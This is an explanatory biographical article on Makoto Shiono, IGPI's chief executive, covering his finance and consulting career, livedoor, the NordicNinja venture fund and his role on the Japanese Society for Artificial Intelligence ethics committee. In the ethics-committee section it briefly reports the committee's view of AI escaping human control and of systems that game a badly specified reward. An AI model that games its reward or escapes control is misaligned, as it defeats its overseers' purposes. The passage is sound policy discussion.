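# Makoto Shiono: career from finance and consulting to chief executive of IGPI

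## Who is Makoto Shiono, and what did he do before he joined IGPI?

Makoto Shiono (塩野誠, born in 1975) is a Japanese management consultant and investor who also writes on technology and international politics. Since 17 December 2025 he has been chief executive of Industrial Growth Platform, Inc. (IGPI, 経営共創基盤), a Tokyo firm that advises companies, invests in them and helps to run them. Older profiles give his earlier titles of partner or managing director. *〈新浪剛史×塩野誠 特別対談前編〉地政学なき経営は淘汰される！ 日本にかつての興銀のような存在が必要なワケ* (山田, 2026) is a conversation between Shiono and Takeshi Niinami, former chairman of the drinks group Suntory, published in September 2026. In it, the editor-in-chief of the business publisher Toyo Keizai introduces Shiono as IGPI's chief executive and as director of management at the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank.

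Before joining IGPI, Shiono worked for about ten years in banking, at a start-up, in strategy consulting and at an internet company, and then earned a law degree in the United States.

### What IGPI is

IGPI grew out of the Industrial Revitalization Corporation of Japan (IRCJ), a state-backed restructuring fund. Kazuhiko Toyama, a consultant who had run the Tokyo firm Corporate Directions, became the fund's chief operating officer when it opened in 2003. It closed in 2007 and he founded IGPI the same year, according to IGPI's partner profiles and JTTRI's *登壇者ご紹介*, a transport research institute's list of speakers. At least four of the partners IGPI profiled in 2025 had worked at the IRCJ. One of them, Takashi Muraoka (村岡), had led the turnarounds of the retailer Daiei and the housebuilder Misawa Homes, and succeeded Toyama as chief executive in 2020. In *CEO就任ご挨拶*, his greeting on taking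 office, he wrote that the founders thought Japanese companies probably lacked management, because Japan had money, technology and well-developed methods of strategy, yet many of its companies kept losing ground abroad while productivity at home stood still. The firm's Japanese name, which means roughly "platform for creating management together", reflects this view.

IGPI's staff work inside client companies, making changes alongside the managers. The World Economic Forum's *Industrial Growth Platform (IGPI)* lists management consulting, advice on mergers and acquisitions, hands-on management support, and investment of the firm's own capital combined with such support. Muraoka described consulting and investment as the two wheels of the business, which ranges from strategy for global corporations to succession planning (even help with wills) for old family firms and the running of buses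 and airports. In 2020 the firm had a little over 200 staff and the group more than 5,000; the transport companies it controls presumably account for much of the difference. Muraoka also explained that IGPI is a partnership and that Toyama is not its sole owner. Its partners, 17 at the time, jointly own it and are jointly responsible for its management. A partner (共同経営者) at IGPI is therefore a co-owner, and a change of chief executive does not mean a change of owner.

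Shiono was not one of the IRCJ veterans. He arrived a year after the founding, by a different road.

### A dated career

The most reliable source for Shiono's career before IGPI is INCLUSIVE's *有価証券報告書* (2025), the annual securities report of a small Tokyo-listed media and branding company. Shiono sat on its board as an outside director, a non-executive member who supervises the executives. Listed companies in Japan must file such a report every year, with a dated career history for each director. INCLUSIVE filed this one on 30 June 2025, and Shiono's entry is on page 55.

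| Start | Organisation | Its business | What INCLUSIVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Citibank, N.A. | American commercial bank | Joined |
| October 1999 | Goldman Sachs Securities | Securities arm of the American investment bank | Joined |
| August 2000 | EC-watch.com | Not described | Chief financial officer |
| September 2001 | Bain & Company | American strategy consultancy | Joined |
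| April 2003 | livedoor | Internet services | Joined |
| May 2008 | Washington University School of Law | University law school | Completed a master's in law |
| July 2008 | IGPI | Consulting and investment | Joined |

The list gives a starting month for each job but no duties, departments or leaving dates, and it includes a title only for EC-watch.com. It also contains at least one error, a misprinted character in IGPI's name in a later line. But a listed company filed the document under securities law, and it is far more precise than the short profiles that IGPI and the think tank publish, which omit his earlier employers.

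### Keio and St. Louis

Shiono has a BA in political science from the Faculty of Law at Keio University, a private university in Tokyo, according to International House of Japan's *Makoto Shiono*, a profile from the organisation that houses the think tank. IGPI describes the degree less exactly as a BA in law, because Keio teaches political science within that faculty. According to the profile, he belonged to a research group that studied American politics under the political scientist Fumiaki Kubo. His later writing on technology and international politics therefore has some roots in his university studies.

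His second degree is a Master of Laws (LLM), which he completed in May 2008. The profiles by IGPI, the International House and the Institute of Geoeconomics all give the school as Washington University in St. Louis. INCLUSIVE gives only the Japanese name ワシントン大学, which could also mean the University of Washington in Seattle.

Neither Shiono's LLM nor his Keio degree in political science licenses him to practise law. INCLUSIVE's filing and the three profiles don't list a bar examination or admission to a bar. The omission is some evidence that he isn't a lawyer, because IGPI's profile of Toyama does mention that Toyama passed the Japanese bar examination. Shiono can safely be described as a consultant and investor with a postgraduate degree in law.

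### Two banks, a start-up and Bain

Shiono was 22 when he joined Citibank in April, the month when Japanese employers traditionally take on new graduates, so this was very likely his first job after Keio. INCLUSIVE gives only an employer and a month for Citibank, Goldman Sachs and Bain. It is therefore unclear whether he lent money, traded securities or advised on deals at the two banks, or what kind of client he served at Bain. IGPI credits him with 20 years of experience in private equity, meaning investment in companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange, but does not tie any of those years to a particular employer.

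Going by the dates, if Shiono held one job at a time, he spent at most 18 months at Citibank, 10 at Goldman Sachs, 13 at EC-watch.com and 19 at Bain. These were short jobs early in his career, so the famous names in a biography are limited evidence of expertise. But by the age of 27 he had broad experience, having worked in commercial banking, investment banking and consulting, and held a finance post inside a company.

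Shiono became chief financial officer of EC-watch.com, the most obscure of the four employers, at 24, which suggests that the firm was small and young. INCLUSIVE does not describe the company, but "EC" is the usual Japanese shorthand for electronic commerce, so it was probably an internet business. The timing was awkward, because American technology shares had peaked in March 2000 and investors were growing warier of internet start-ups. He was at Bain thirteen months after taking the job.

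### livedoor

The April 2003 entry refers to livedoor, which later became the subject of one of Japan's best-known securities cases. Takafumi Horie founded the company in the mid-1990s as a website design business. It expanded into internet access, a web portal and blogs, and employed more than 1,000 people at its peak. It was previously called Edge, and may still have had that name when Shiono joined. INCLUSIVE lists only "livedoor", but Japanese career summaries often use a former employer's later name.

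livedoor grew largely by taking over other companies, often with its own shares as payment, and that made its share price unusually important. 金融庁's *ライブドアに関して報道されている問題点と証券会社に期待される役割* (2006), a paper in which Japan's Financial Services Agency set out the problems then in the press, counts five share splits that together turned one original share into 360,000. The split of February 2004 alone was 100 for one. Under the rules of the day about 50 days passed before holders could trade the new shares, and prices swung wildly in the meantime; from January 2004 livedoor's rose by the daily limit on 15 trading days in a row. A year later the group bought about 30 per cent of the radio company Nippon Broadcasting through the Tokyo exchange's off-hours system, where the duty to make a public tender offer did not apply. Critics held that the purchase kept to the letter of securities law and offended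 its spirit, according to 金融庁's *これまでに報道された取引委託者に関する問題点* (2006), and an amendment closed the gap in June 2005.

A separate criminal case followed in 2006, over false information and false accounts. In October 2004 a subsidiary, livedoor Marketing, had announced that it would acquire Money Life in exchange for new shares. An investment partnership that livedoor funded and in effect controlled had already bought Money Life for cash four months earlier, so the new shares went to the partnership. The subsidiary then used invented sales to report a return to full profit, when it had made a loss. Prosecutors brought charges over this on 13 February 2006. The authorities also pursued livedoor's own accounts for the year to September 2004. By the agency's summary, the former president and others had inflated profits in those accounts and used a chain of partnerships to hide sales of the company's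 own shares. A month after the first charges, the market watchdog filed a criminal complaint against Horie and other former executives. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Kaoru Yosano* (2006), the minister then in charge called their actions typical violations of securities law. The Tokyo Stock Exchange delisted livedoor that April, and in March 2007 a court sentenced Horie to two and a half years in prison.

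Nothing in INCLUSIVE's filing or in the three profiles connects Shiono with these transactions. The filing shows that he joined the company, but working there is not evidence that he took part in the offences. It names only the parent company, without a department or subsidiary, so it doesn't show what work he did.

The date he left livedoor is missing too, though other dates narrow the range. An LLM normally takes one academic year, so a student who finished in May 2008 would ordinarily have been in St. Louis by the autumn of 2007. National Diet Library's *塩野, 誠* (2007), a catalogue record that Japan's national library created in May 2007 from one of his books, lists his occupation as "consultant". This would fit a departure from livedoor before then, but it is weak evidence because the library revised the record in 2013 and may have added the occupation then. Two of INCLUSIVE's executives,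 its founder Makoto Fujita and its deputy president, joined livedoor in April 2005, but without a leaving date for Shiono, the filing doesn't show whether he worked alongside them.

He joined IGPI in July 2008, two months after finishing the degree. Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. Muraoka recalled that the financial crisis that followed was an early test of the year-old firm's founding idea, as many client companies needed rescue or restructuring.

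## What has he done at IGPI and as an investor?

Shiono became a partner at IGPI three and a half years after he joined, and chief executive after seventeen years there. During that time he advised companies on strategy and acquisitions, and from 2017 he invested abroad through a joint venture with a state-owned bank. Much more public information is available about his investing than about his advice.

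### From partner to chief executive

The dates up to 2024 come from INCLUSIVE's securities report of June 2025, and the last from IGPI's *Appointment of Makoto Shiono as CEO*.

| Start | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | IGPI | Joined |
| January 2012 | IGPI | Partner and managing director |
| June 2017 | JBIC IG Partners | Representative director and chief investment officer |
| June 2024 | JBIC IG Partners | Executive officer |
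| October 2024 | IGPI | Director, "CLO" and managing director |
| October 2024 | IGPI Group | Partner |
| 17 December 2025 | IGPI | Chief executive |

Neither INCLUSIVE nor IGPI spells out "CLO". Chief legal officer is a natural guess because he has a law degree, but companies also use the letters for heads of logistics and of learning. He had been on an IGPI board before October 2024, since the firm's house magazine gave his title as director in 2019.

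The October 2024 entries reflect a reorganisation. Until then, a single company did the consulting, held the minority stakes and owned the group's other businesses. On 1 October that company renamed itself IGPI Group (IGPIグループ, 2024) and became a holding company, which owns and oversees other firms but runs no business of its own. It handed the consulting and minority investment to a company formed that April, which took over the name IGPI. The bus operators and the airport belong to a third company, Japan Platform of Industrial Transformation. Shiono therefore heads the consultancy, not the transport businesses or the group as a whole.

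Shiono almost certainly succeeded Takashi Muraoka as chief executive of IGPI, though IGPI's notice of his appointment names no predecessor. At the time of the split, Muraoka was chief executive of both companies (the English announcement by IGPI (2024) calls him "managing partner"). In IGPIグループ's *IGPI グループおよび経営共創基盤、本社移転のお知らせ* (2026), a notice about new offices, Muraoka still heads the parent and Shiono heads IGPI. Because Muraoka kept the senior of his two posts, this handover was narrower than Toyama's to Muraoka in 2020, which covered the whole firm.

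Shiono kept his own practice after his promotion. In January 2026 Audible's listing of the IGPI podcast, which he hosts, described him as both chief executive and head of the mergers and acquisitions advisory group. On 11 May the firm moved from Marunouchi to the Toranomon Hills Mori Tower, its third office since it started in Akihabara. In October 2024 the group's standard description of itself listed consulting offices in Japan, Asia and Australia, but by May 2026 Australia had been dropped. The firm may have closed or shrunk its Australian operation, though the change could be just an edit.

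In August 2026 the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry association, certified IGPI's AI governance, meaning its rules and responsibilities for controlling its own use of AI. The certificate was issued under the association's first third-party certification scheme. IGPI's *経営共創基盤、「C認証（AI Governance Core Certification）」を取得* (2026) presents the review as a basis for further improvement and gives no details of the criteria or of IGPI's internal rules. The certifier was also closer to the firm than "third-party" suggests, because IGPI Group's 2025 partner profiles list Takayoshi Kawakami, one of Shiono's fellow partners, as a board member of the association. There is no sign that Kawakami had any part in the decision, but the link is a reason to treat the certificate as modest evidence.

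### Strategy, mergers and AI projects

The fullest description of his advisory work is in IGPI's *MBA留学生と考えるキャリア論* (2026), a flyer for a recruiting seminar for Japanese students on MBA and other graduate courses abroad. The flyer lists restructuring, corporate reform, strategy, carrying out mergers and acquisitions, and communication with capital markets. Many of the projects involve large companies developing businesses or investing across borders.

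IGPI names no clients and describes no deals in its profiles of Shiono. Its profiles of Muraoka and another partner, Yukihiro Tahara, do name companies they worked to turn around, but those cases date from their time at the IRCJ, whose rescues were public. Advisers on private deals normally owe their clients confidentiality, so the lack of names does not reflect badly on Shiono. However, outsiders cannot judge how good the advice was or how large the deals were.

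IGPI associates him most closely with mergers and acquisitions. He already belonged to that advisory group in March 2025, when he and a colleague, 波多野舞子, recorded an episode of the podcast about why acquisitions fail. They started from the premise that Japanese companies increasingly need acquisitions but are still bad at them.

The details of his AI work are less clear. A biographical note from 2019 lists many projects on AI and the internet of things (machines and sensors that exchange data over networks), in which he worked on company-wide strategy or new business development. This suggests that he advised companies on what to do with the technology and left others to build the systems. The note also lists him as a director of two subsidiaries, IGPI Business Analytics & Intelligence and IGPI Technology. Kawakami was chief executive of the first by 2025.

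IGPI's interests in AI extended beyond Shiono's own work. Muraoka wrote in 2020 that the firm had been early to sell services in AI and big data, helped by a partnership with the Matsuo laboratory at the University of Tokyo. In May 2019 IGPI bought newly issued shares in ACES, a company that develops AI and sells services based on it. IGPI does not connect Shiono with the partnership or the investment. As chief executive, he has made AI part of the firm's pitch. He argues in *Top message* that advances in AI make consultants who can move people more valuable.

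### JBIC IG Partners

In June 2017, IGPI and the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state-owned bank that finances Japanese business abroad, set up JBIC IG Partners. Shiono became its chief investment officer that month. He was also a representative director, which under Japanese company law gave him the power to bind the company. JBIC's chairman, Tadashi Maeda, was also on IGPI Group's advisory board in 2025.

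JBIC IG Partners advises funds that invest outside Japan. It helps set up the funds and recommends investments, but the funds are separate legal entities that hold their own investors' money. In October 2024 IGPIグループ listed four of them: JB Nordic Fund I, NordicNinja Fund II, ff Red & White and the India-Japan Fund. Shiono led the company's investment side, and 小杉俊行 was then its chief executive.

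His present position there is unclear. He became an executive officer in June 2024, and a year later INCLUSIVE listed both that post and the 2017 post as current. In Japan an executive officer (執行役員) is usually a senior manager without a seat on the board. He may have held both posts, or the newer one may have replaced the older one without INCLUSIVE marking the older one as ended. IGPI's 2026 flyer still mentioned the role of chief investment officer, but the wording doesn't make clear whether he still held it.

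The flyers also differ on where he invested. The 2026 flyer mentions Russia and Europe, while IGPI's *MBA留学生と考えるキャリア論* (2025) lists Europe and India for his recent work. None of the four funds listed in 2024 has a name that suggests a link to Russia, and Japan's sanctions after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have made new investments there very difficult for a joint venture with a state bank. His Russian work therefore probably dates from the early years. IGPI names no companies and gives no sums for his work in Russia or India.

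### NordicNinja

The Nordic and Baltic fund is the best-documented of these investments, mainly because Shiono wrote about it himself. In *北欧バルトの忍者ベンチャーキャピタルはなぜ注目されたか？*, an article for IGPI's house magazine, Shiono (2019) explained why a Japanese group had gone to Helsinki and Tallinn to finance start-ups. The article is good evidence of his reasoning and of how the fund worked, but weaker evidence of its performance, because he was on the board of the firm he described and was writing for its co-owner's clients.

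NordicNinja is the trading name of JB Nordic Ventures, a Finnish company that advises the fund. JBIC IG Partners founded it with BaltCap, which Shiono called one of Estonia's largest private equity firms. The two signed the agreements in January 2019 and were joint general partners, who manage a fund and are legally responsible for it. The investors included JBIC and three Japanese manufacturers, Omron, Panasonic and Honda. The fund totalled €100 million, about ¥12 billion at the time, and Shiono described it as one of the largest venture funds devoted to the region.

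Other people handled most of the daily management. The team recruited Marek Kiisa, a well-known Estonian investor who had been managing partner of the venture firm Superangel, and Claes Mikko Nilsen, a former director of the Finnish Business Angels Network, who suggested the name. Jesse Saarela, a former investment banker, worked from Estonia. Shinichi Nikkuni and a colleague came from JBIC IG Partners. Shiono sat on the board with Peeter Saks, BaltCap's chief executive.

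IGPI's 2025 flyer says that Shiono founded NordicNinja, but others should share the credit. IGPI Group's profile of Nikkuni says that Nikkuni helped to establish JBIC IG Partners and launched the fund, and by 2025 he was NordicNinja's managing partner. As far as the documents show, Shiono helped create the firm, oversaw it as a director and made the case for it in Japan.

### Why not Silicon Valley?

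Shiono wrote that people in Japan and abroad kept asking him why the fund did not invest in Silicon Valley or Israel. He answered that the Nordic and Baltic countries still had space.

A venture fund usually earns most of its profit from a few companies, so an investor who never hears about the best start-ups, or whom their founders turn away, does badly even in a flourishing market. Shiono thought a newcomer might have found a way into Silicon Valley in the few years after the dot-com crash of 2001. By 2019 the same established firms on Sand Hill Road, the Californian street where many venture capitalists work, took the good deals. A new investor needed something exceptional to join them, such as a record as a founder or an enormous amount of money. Company valuations and fund sizes were also rising every year. In the Nordic and Baltic countries, he argued, no giant regional fund dominated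 the market.

He supported this with figures for eight countries: Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Together they had 32.85 million people, fewer than greater Tokyo, and an economy of $1,756 billion, compared with $2,828 billion for Britain. Yet their start-ups completed 806 funding rounds in 2017, close to Britain's 866. Because the eight countries had half Britain's population, they had about 25 rounds per million people, compared with 13 in Britain. Estonia had 31 entrepreneurs per 100,000 inhabitants and Finland 22, compared with 21 in Israel.

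Shiono saw the small home markets as part of the attraction. Founders knew that their own country could not support a large company, so they planned for Europe, Africa or the United States from the start and launched in English alongside the local language. He also pointed to Finland's industrial policy after Nokia's decline, Estonia's digital government and the many hardware engineers in Sweden, which, unlike Israel, has a car industry. That last point mattered to investors like Honda and Panasonic.

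These figures show that the region had plenty of start-ups. They are less useful for judging whether it had room for another investor, because somebody had already financed each of those 806 rounds. The count also treats a small seed investment the same as a €50 million one. Measuring crowding would require the capital available per start-up, or the prices that investors paid for comparable companies in the two places, and Shiono gave neither. The fund's size is better evidence for his claim. If €100 million was enough to make a newcomer one of the region's leading funds, large pools of local capital must have been scarce.

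His account of the team also qualifies the claim, because it suggests that the space was there for an outsider who hired insiders. He described the local start-up community as open but closely knit, and said that Kiisa and Nilsen gave the fund access to local networks from the beginning. This was still a much cheaper way in than Silicon Valley offered, and it seems to have worked at first, since more than 100 companies had come forward as candidates for investment within about half a year. However, that figure reflects interest in a new source of money and is little evidence of the companies' quality.

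Shiono also had political reasons to expect that Europe and Japan would have a good deal to share. Both had to find a position between the United States and China, and both worried about the power of the big American internet platforms.

### MaaS Global and the second fund

The first investment was in MaaS Global, a Helsinki company whose app, Whim, sold public transport, taxis and other travel in one package. "MaaS" stands for mobility as a service, the idea that people would buy their travel through one app and have less need to own a car. The investment fitted IGPI's interests because the group ran buses across eastern Japan. In the same issue of the magazine, the managers of the bus business wrote that Helsinki already had flat-rate travel that included taxis, and that large Japanese cities might follow.

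MaaS Global went bankrupt in 2024. This counts against the choice of company and against the hope that a subscription app could make money by reselling other operators' transport. It is weak evidence about the fund, since venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few successes to cover the losses. Shiono's article did not give the size of the stake, so the loss is unknown.

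NordicNinja had a second fund by October 2024. In 2025 Nikkuni was leading investments in what IGPI Group calls deeptech (companies built on new science or engineering) and sat on the boards of several of these companies. The second fund is a mildly good sign, because some investors were willing to commit money after seeing the first at work. But managers commonly raise a second fund before the first has sold most of its holdings, and venture funds typically run for about ten years, which would take the first one to around 2029. IGPI's releases and profiles give no rate of return for either fund, so it is unclear whether Shiono's bet on the region has paid off.

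### Outside directorships

Shiono has also been an outside director of at least four companies: beBit, Septeni, INCLUSIVE and NewsPicks, a Japanese business news service. The 2019 note lists the NewsPicks seat without a starting date. He had presumably left it by December 2025, because IGPI listed only the other three when it appointed him chief executive.

beBit is a Tokyo firm that helps companies to improve their digital services. IGPI gives no starting date for this seat, and INCLUSIVE leaves it out of his career history altogether, which shows that the history is incomplete. He joined the board of Septeni Holdings, an internet advertising group, in June 2024. IGPI writes "SEPTENI CO.,LTD.", but INCLUSIVE names the holding company.

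INCLUSIVE's own board is the one where there is some record of his work. He joined in June 2022, and in the year to March 2025 he attended all 18 meetings, which dealt with matters such as new investments and the sale of subsidiaries. INCLUSIVE says that it chose him for his experience as a manager and expects neutral advice and supervision from him. He held no shares in the company. It made a net loss of ¥1.07 billion on sales of ¥4.9 billion that year, after a profit of ¥314 million the year before. Neither the loss nor his attendance shows how well he did as an outside director or how hard he pressed the executives.

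Takafumi Horie, livedoor's founder, was INCLUSIVE's third-largest shareholder in March 2025 with 5.43 per cent, and Interstellar Technologies, the rocket company he founded, held another 3.97 per cent. INCLUSIVE states that its outside directors have no personal, financial or business ties with it. The livedoor past that Shiono shares with INCLUSIVE's founder and deputy president does not contradict that, but a shareholder who wanted a director with no previous connection to the founder might have preferred someone else.

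His current term at INCLUSIVE runs until the shareholders' meeting for the year ending March 2027, so he should still be there unless he has resigned. IGPI's December 2025 list is the latest confirmation of his positions at beBit and Septeni.

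## What was his part in the AI society's ethics committee?

Shiono sat on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 人工知能学会), the country's learned society for AI researchers, when the committee wrote the society's Ethical Guidelines of February 2017. He co-signed the committee's article on AI and ethics and spoke at its public debate in May 2017. No document credits him with a specific passage of the guidelines.

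### Why the society wanted a committee

JSAI founded the committee in 2014, when public interest in AI was rising. JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」* (2017), a detailed record of the May 2017 debate, gives the fullest account of what followed. In it the chair, the University of Tokyo AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, recalls that the members repeatedly discussed what "AI ethics" meant and could not even agree on what AI was. They settled for the more modest task of stating researchers' own duties.

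A member of the public traced the committee's origins to "the cover problem", presumably the row in early 2014 over a cover of the society's journal that showed a female robot holding a broom.

The committee had another motive, according to slides it showed in June 2016. Its members worried that, with AI in fashion, somebody outside the field would publish something like "three laws of AI" without much thought. They also wanted to keep the subject from becoming a political or marketing tool. The committee's stated mission was to clarify AI's good and bad effects on society and discuss them in public, but it clearly also wanted researchers to have a strong voice in that discussion.

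The slides list nine members. Six were academics: Matsuo, Koichi Hori and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics and Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University. Satoshi Hase wrote science fiction and fantasy novels, and Katsue Nagakura was a science writer. Shiono, then a partner at the consulting and investment firm IGPI, was the only member from a company.

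How Shiono came to join the committee is undocumented. He may have joined through Matsuo, whose laboratory has had a partnership with IGPI, though it is unclear whether the partnership began before Shiono joined. Shiono also reportedly wrote an introductory book on AI with Matsuo in 2014, but neither the committee's papers nor IGPI's 2019 note on his career mentions it, so it remains unconfirmed here.

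### The draft of June 2016

The committee presented a draft code of ethics at the society's annual conference on 6 June 2016 and warned that it was not JSAI's official view. Its ten articles covered contribution to humanity, honesty, fairness, self-improvement, checking results and warning of dangers, educating the public, obeying the law, respect for others, privacy, and accountability. Under the draft, everyone who researches or develops AI would swear to observe the code, whether or not they belonged to the society.

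The philosopher Shun Tutiya, who also spoke that day, argued in his slides that AI researchers should not yet talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they had to society for the results of their work, and because they were only one element in a society that contained AI. He therefore considered a code essential, and compared it to the Hippocratic oath, as a way for researchers to declare that they were not a cult. But he thought some of the articles overlapped or were confused, and he wanted another clause committing members to follow the code and make others follow it. He also advised the committee not to declare what it could not do.

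JSAI put the draft on a new website the next day and opened it to online comments. On 30 June, it posted a report of the debate and replies to the audience's comments.

### What Shiono signed in September 2016

That September, all nine members, including Shiono, signed *人工知能と倫理* ("AI and ethics"; Matsuo, Nishida, Hori and colleagues, 2016), an article in the society's journal. According to a footnote, the committee largely agreed on the views in it, so Shiono may have privately disagreed with some of them. The article does not show who wrote which parts.

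The article treats the risk of AI escaping human control as remote. Nearly all the experts on the committee were sceptical about it because nobody at the time knew a workable way to build an AI that improved itself, but the signatories conceded that experts have misjudged technology before. They found some technical work on accidents convincing, including a Google Brain analysis of systems that pursue a badly specified goal or find a shortcut to their reward.

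They thought the people who use AI were a more pressing risk, and cited a July 2016 case in which Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. They considered military use of AI unthinkable in Japan but called for early international discussion of it, and suggested that the country might become known for using AI peacefully. They also worried that conversational programs could win people's affection and then sell them things or lead them into wrongdoing.

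On employment, they preferred the consultancy McKinsey's finding that AI removes tasks more than whole occupations. They added that economic growth matters because a growing country has more ways to redistribute income.

### From code to guidelines

The committee revised the draft in December 2016, using comments from the public, ethics specialists and the journal's editors. Matsuo recalled in May 2017 that JSAI's board had at first voted the text down. The board approved an amended version in February 2017, and JSAI announced the approval on 28 February.

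The resulting Ethical Guidelines apply only to JSAI's members, a narrower group than the draft covered. Members try to follow the guidelines instead of swearing to observe them, as the draft had required.

| Article | What it asks | Main change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Serve peace, safety, welfare and the public interest; protect rights and dignity; try to remove threats to human safety | Removing threats was an outright duty |
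| 2. Laws and regulations | Respect the law, intellectual property and agreements; do not harm others or use AI with intent to harm | Drops an explicit ban on unauthorised access to systems and a call to repair accidental harm |
| 3. Privacy | Respect privacy and handle personal data lawfully | Drops a rule against reusing data without consent |
| 4. Fairness | Take care not to discriminate; try to make AI equally available to all | Drops a list of grounds such as race, sex and disability |
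| 5. Safety | Attend to safety, control and confidentiality; try to inform and caution users | New as a separate article |
| 6. Integrity | Make no false or vague claims; explain the limits of one's own AI honestly | Little changed |
| 7. Responsibility to society | Check the results of one's AI and warn of dangers; try to prevent misuse and protect whistle-blowers | Preventing misuse was an outright duty |
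| 8. Dialogue and self-improvement | Improve public understanding, learn from society, keep developing one's skills and help others to do so | Replaces a duty to "enlighten" the public |
| 9. Compliance by AI | AI must be able to follow the guidelines as members do before it can become a member of society or something close to one | New |

Takeda said at the May debate that "should" had become "endeavour to" during the board's discussions, so that the text would not impose obligations. This is true of several articles, but members must still warn society of potential dangers and must not harm others.

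Article 8 changed in its attitude to the public. Under the draft, researchers were to correct the public's mistaken views of AI, whereas under the final text they are to listen to society and learn from it. The final text also drops a clause for researchers who judged that existing law did not fit the technology. The clause required them to answer for their actions and the results, which seemed to leave some room for breaking outdated rules.

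Several of these changes match Tutiya's advice. The committee merged overlapping articles and made fewer promises it could not keep. It did not adopt his clause on making others comply. In his statement as chair, Matsuo (2017) wrote that there was no immediate plan to check submitted papers or research projects against the guidelines. The guidelines were meant to start a conversation with the public by stating the obvious point that researchers work for society's benefit.

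### Article 9

In the Japanese text, Article 9 requires an AI to obey the same rules as researchers only if it is to join society in some sense. The article does not apply to ordinary software, though newspapers and commentators often describe it without that condition. Matsuo told the May audience that no AI of this kind existed yet. If researchers built one, it would have to comply, and so would any AI it built.

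The draft had no such article, although its privacy clause did cover "systems that contain AI" as well as their makers. Nishida said at the debate that he had pushed for Article 9. His reason was that AI was starting to make driving and financial trading decisions that could endanger people's lives or property, while law and custom had developed to govern dealings between humans. He therefore saw some sense in giving AI a social or legal standing, much as the law does for companies.

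Matsuo mainly wanted to provoke questions, such as what it means to be a member of society. He thought the idea would come naturally to Japanese readers who grew up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. He also compared the article's self-applying nature to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The comparison is a little awkward because the committee had earlier worried that outsiders would issue their own hasty "three laws".

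### The debate of May 2017

The committee defended the guidelines at the next annual conference, on 24 May 2017, where about half the audience were not JSAI members. Its guest was Danit Gal, who led outreach for an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, an international engineering and standards association. Gal praised the guidelines' request that researchers learn from society and their use of the same high standard for people and technology, but she had doubts about Article 9. She asked how humans, who did not yet understand their own intelligence, could build a machine in their image and expect it to be as accountable as they were. She also suggested that if AI was to be a member of society, the guidelines should discuss its rights and duties.

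Hori replied that the committee took no position on whether AI was humanity's equal, because that was for society as a whole to decide. Hase, the novelist, thought Article 9 might need rewriting if AI ever became more ethical than people. These answers show that the article was good at starting an argument, as Matsuo wanted. It is much weaker as a rule, because it has no test of compliance and no provision for who would apply one.

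The audience's written comments raised other objections:

- the text did not deal with technology that has both civilian and military uses;
- it mixed up present and future AI;
- the committee ought to include legal scholars and ethicists.

Matsuo accepted the point about present and future AI. Someone asked whether the guidelines would restrict members' research, and Matsuo said they would not. Nishida added that guidelines with no constraint at all would also be a little strange. He hoped the guidelines would weigh on researchers' consciences and get them to think about more than papers and business.

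### Shiono's questions

Shiono's recorded remarks come from this debate, where he was the designated discussant for *Ethically Aligned Design*, the 138-page document that Gal's initiative had published in December 2016. He asked her whether it was binding, and said that guidelines needed a realistic side to matter in AI development. According to JSAI's English summary of the debate, Gal answered "in short no, but in a longer answer, yes". The document was not binding, but the IEEE could turn its recommendations into technical standards. Shiono's question also applied to his own committee's guidelines, which had no such route to enforcement.

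He then brought up autonomous AI weapons, which he called an urgent issue. He said other countries were debating whether to regulate them, but Japan had almost no such debate. Gal replied that these weapons were already in use. She had worked on developing such weapons during her military service in Israel, and she expected some countries to continue even under a ban.

Shiono then asked whether researchers should have to think about military matters at all, given that ethics could not avoid them. Gal called this a heavy burden for engineers but thought they should keep possible misuse in mind, and asked the panel whether people should build something just because they can. Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications and Hattori both said that engineers would build what was technically possible. Takeda would too, but he doubted that good intentions guaranteed good results.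 He suggested that researchers might have to list and assess the possible harms of whatever they created.

Hori called Shiono's question "a bit rough", because the answer could differ for an individual, a research community, a learned society and a whole country. Hori would never do military research himself, but he pointed out that even a program for playing shogi, Japanese chess, could help plan a campaign. His objection is fair, but Shiono had raised a subject that the guidelines barely cover. Matsuo closed the evening by saying he wanted the committee to discuss security and autonomous AI in more depth.

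It did so on 5 June 2018. JSAI's *AIに関わる安全保障技術をめぐる世界の潮流* (2018) announces a public session on AI and security technology, with an academic and a Foreign Ministry official who worked on the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The announcement does not name Shiono, so it is impossible to tell whether his questions influenced the choice of topic.

### When he was a member

Shiono joined the committee between its founding in 2014 and June 2016, when the slides listed him as a member. He sat on a panel in May 2017 and was very probably still a member then, but the panel also included people who were not on the 2016 list, so this is not quite proof. By the summer of 2019, IGPI's house magazine described him as a former member. The most likely time for his departure is the summer of 2018, because JSAI posted a greeting from a new chair and updated the list of members on 6 August that year.

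The committee continued after he left. In November 2019 it chose the first winners of an award for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI, and in 2022 it held a symposium on AI, creativity and copyright. On 25 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, JSAI published a message on large generative models, which produce text and images. In May 2026 the committee reported on the third round of its award, and on 13 June JSAI issued a proposal to mark its 40th anniversary.

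## What public roles has he held, and what does he argue about AI and geopolitics?

Shiono has sat on at least four Japanese government advisory panels. Since 2023 he has also written on AI and international politics for the Institute of Geoeconomics (IOG), where he holds two posts. He argues that generative AI is a source of national power and that Japan should not depend entirely on other countries' models.

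### Government, business and think-tank posts

| Post | What the body does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Planning committee, Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters | Discusses the government's yearly plan for patents, copyright and related policy | Probably current in October 2025 |
| Working group on key and strategic areas, under the same headquarters | Considers the fields in which Japan should try to shape technical standards | Probably current in October 2025 |
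| Working group of the Green Innovation Project Subcommittee, Industrial Structure Council | Reviews projects that the state's ¥2 trillion Green Innovation Fund pays for | Probably over |
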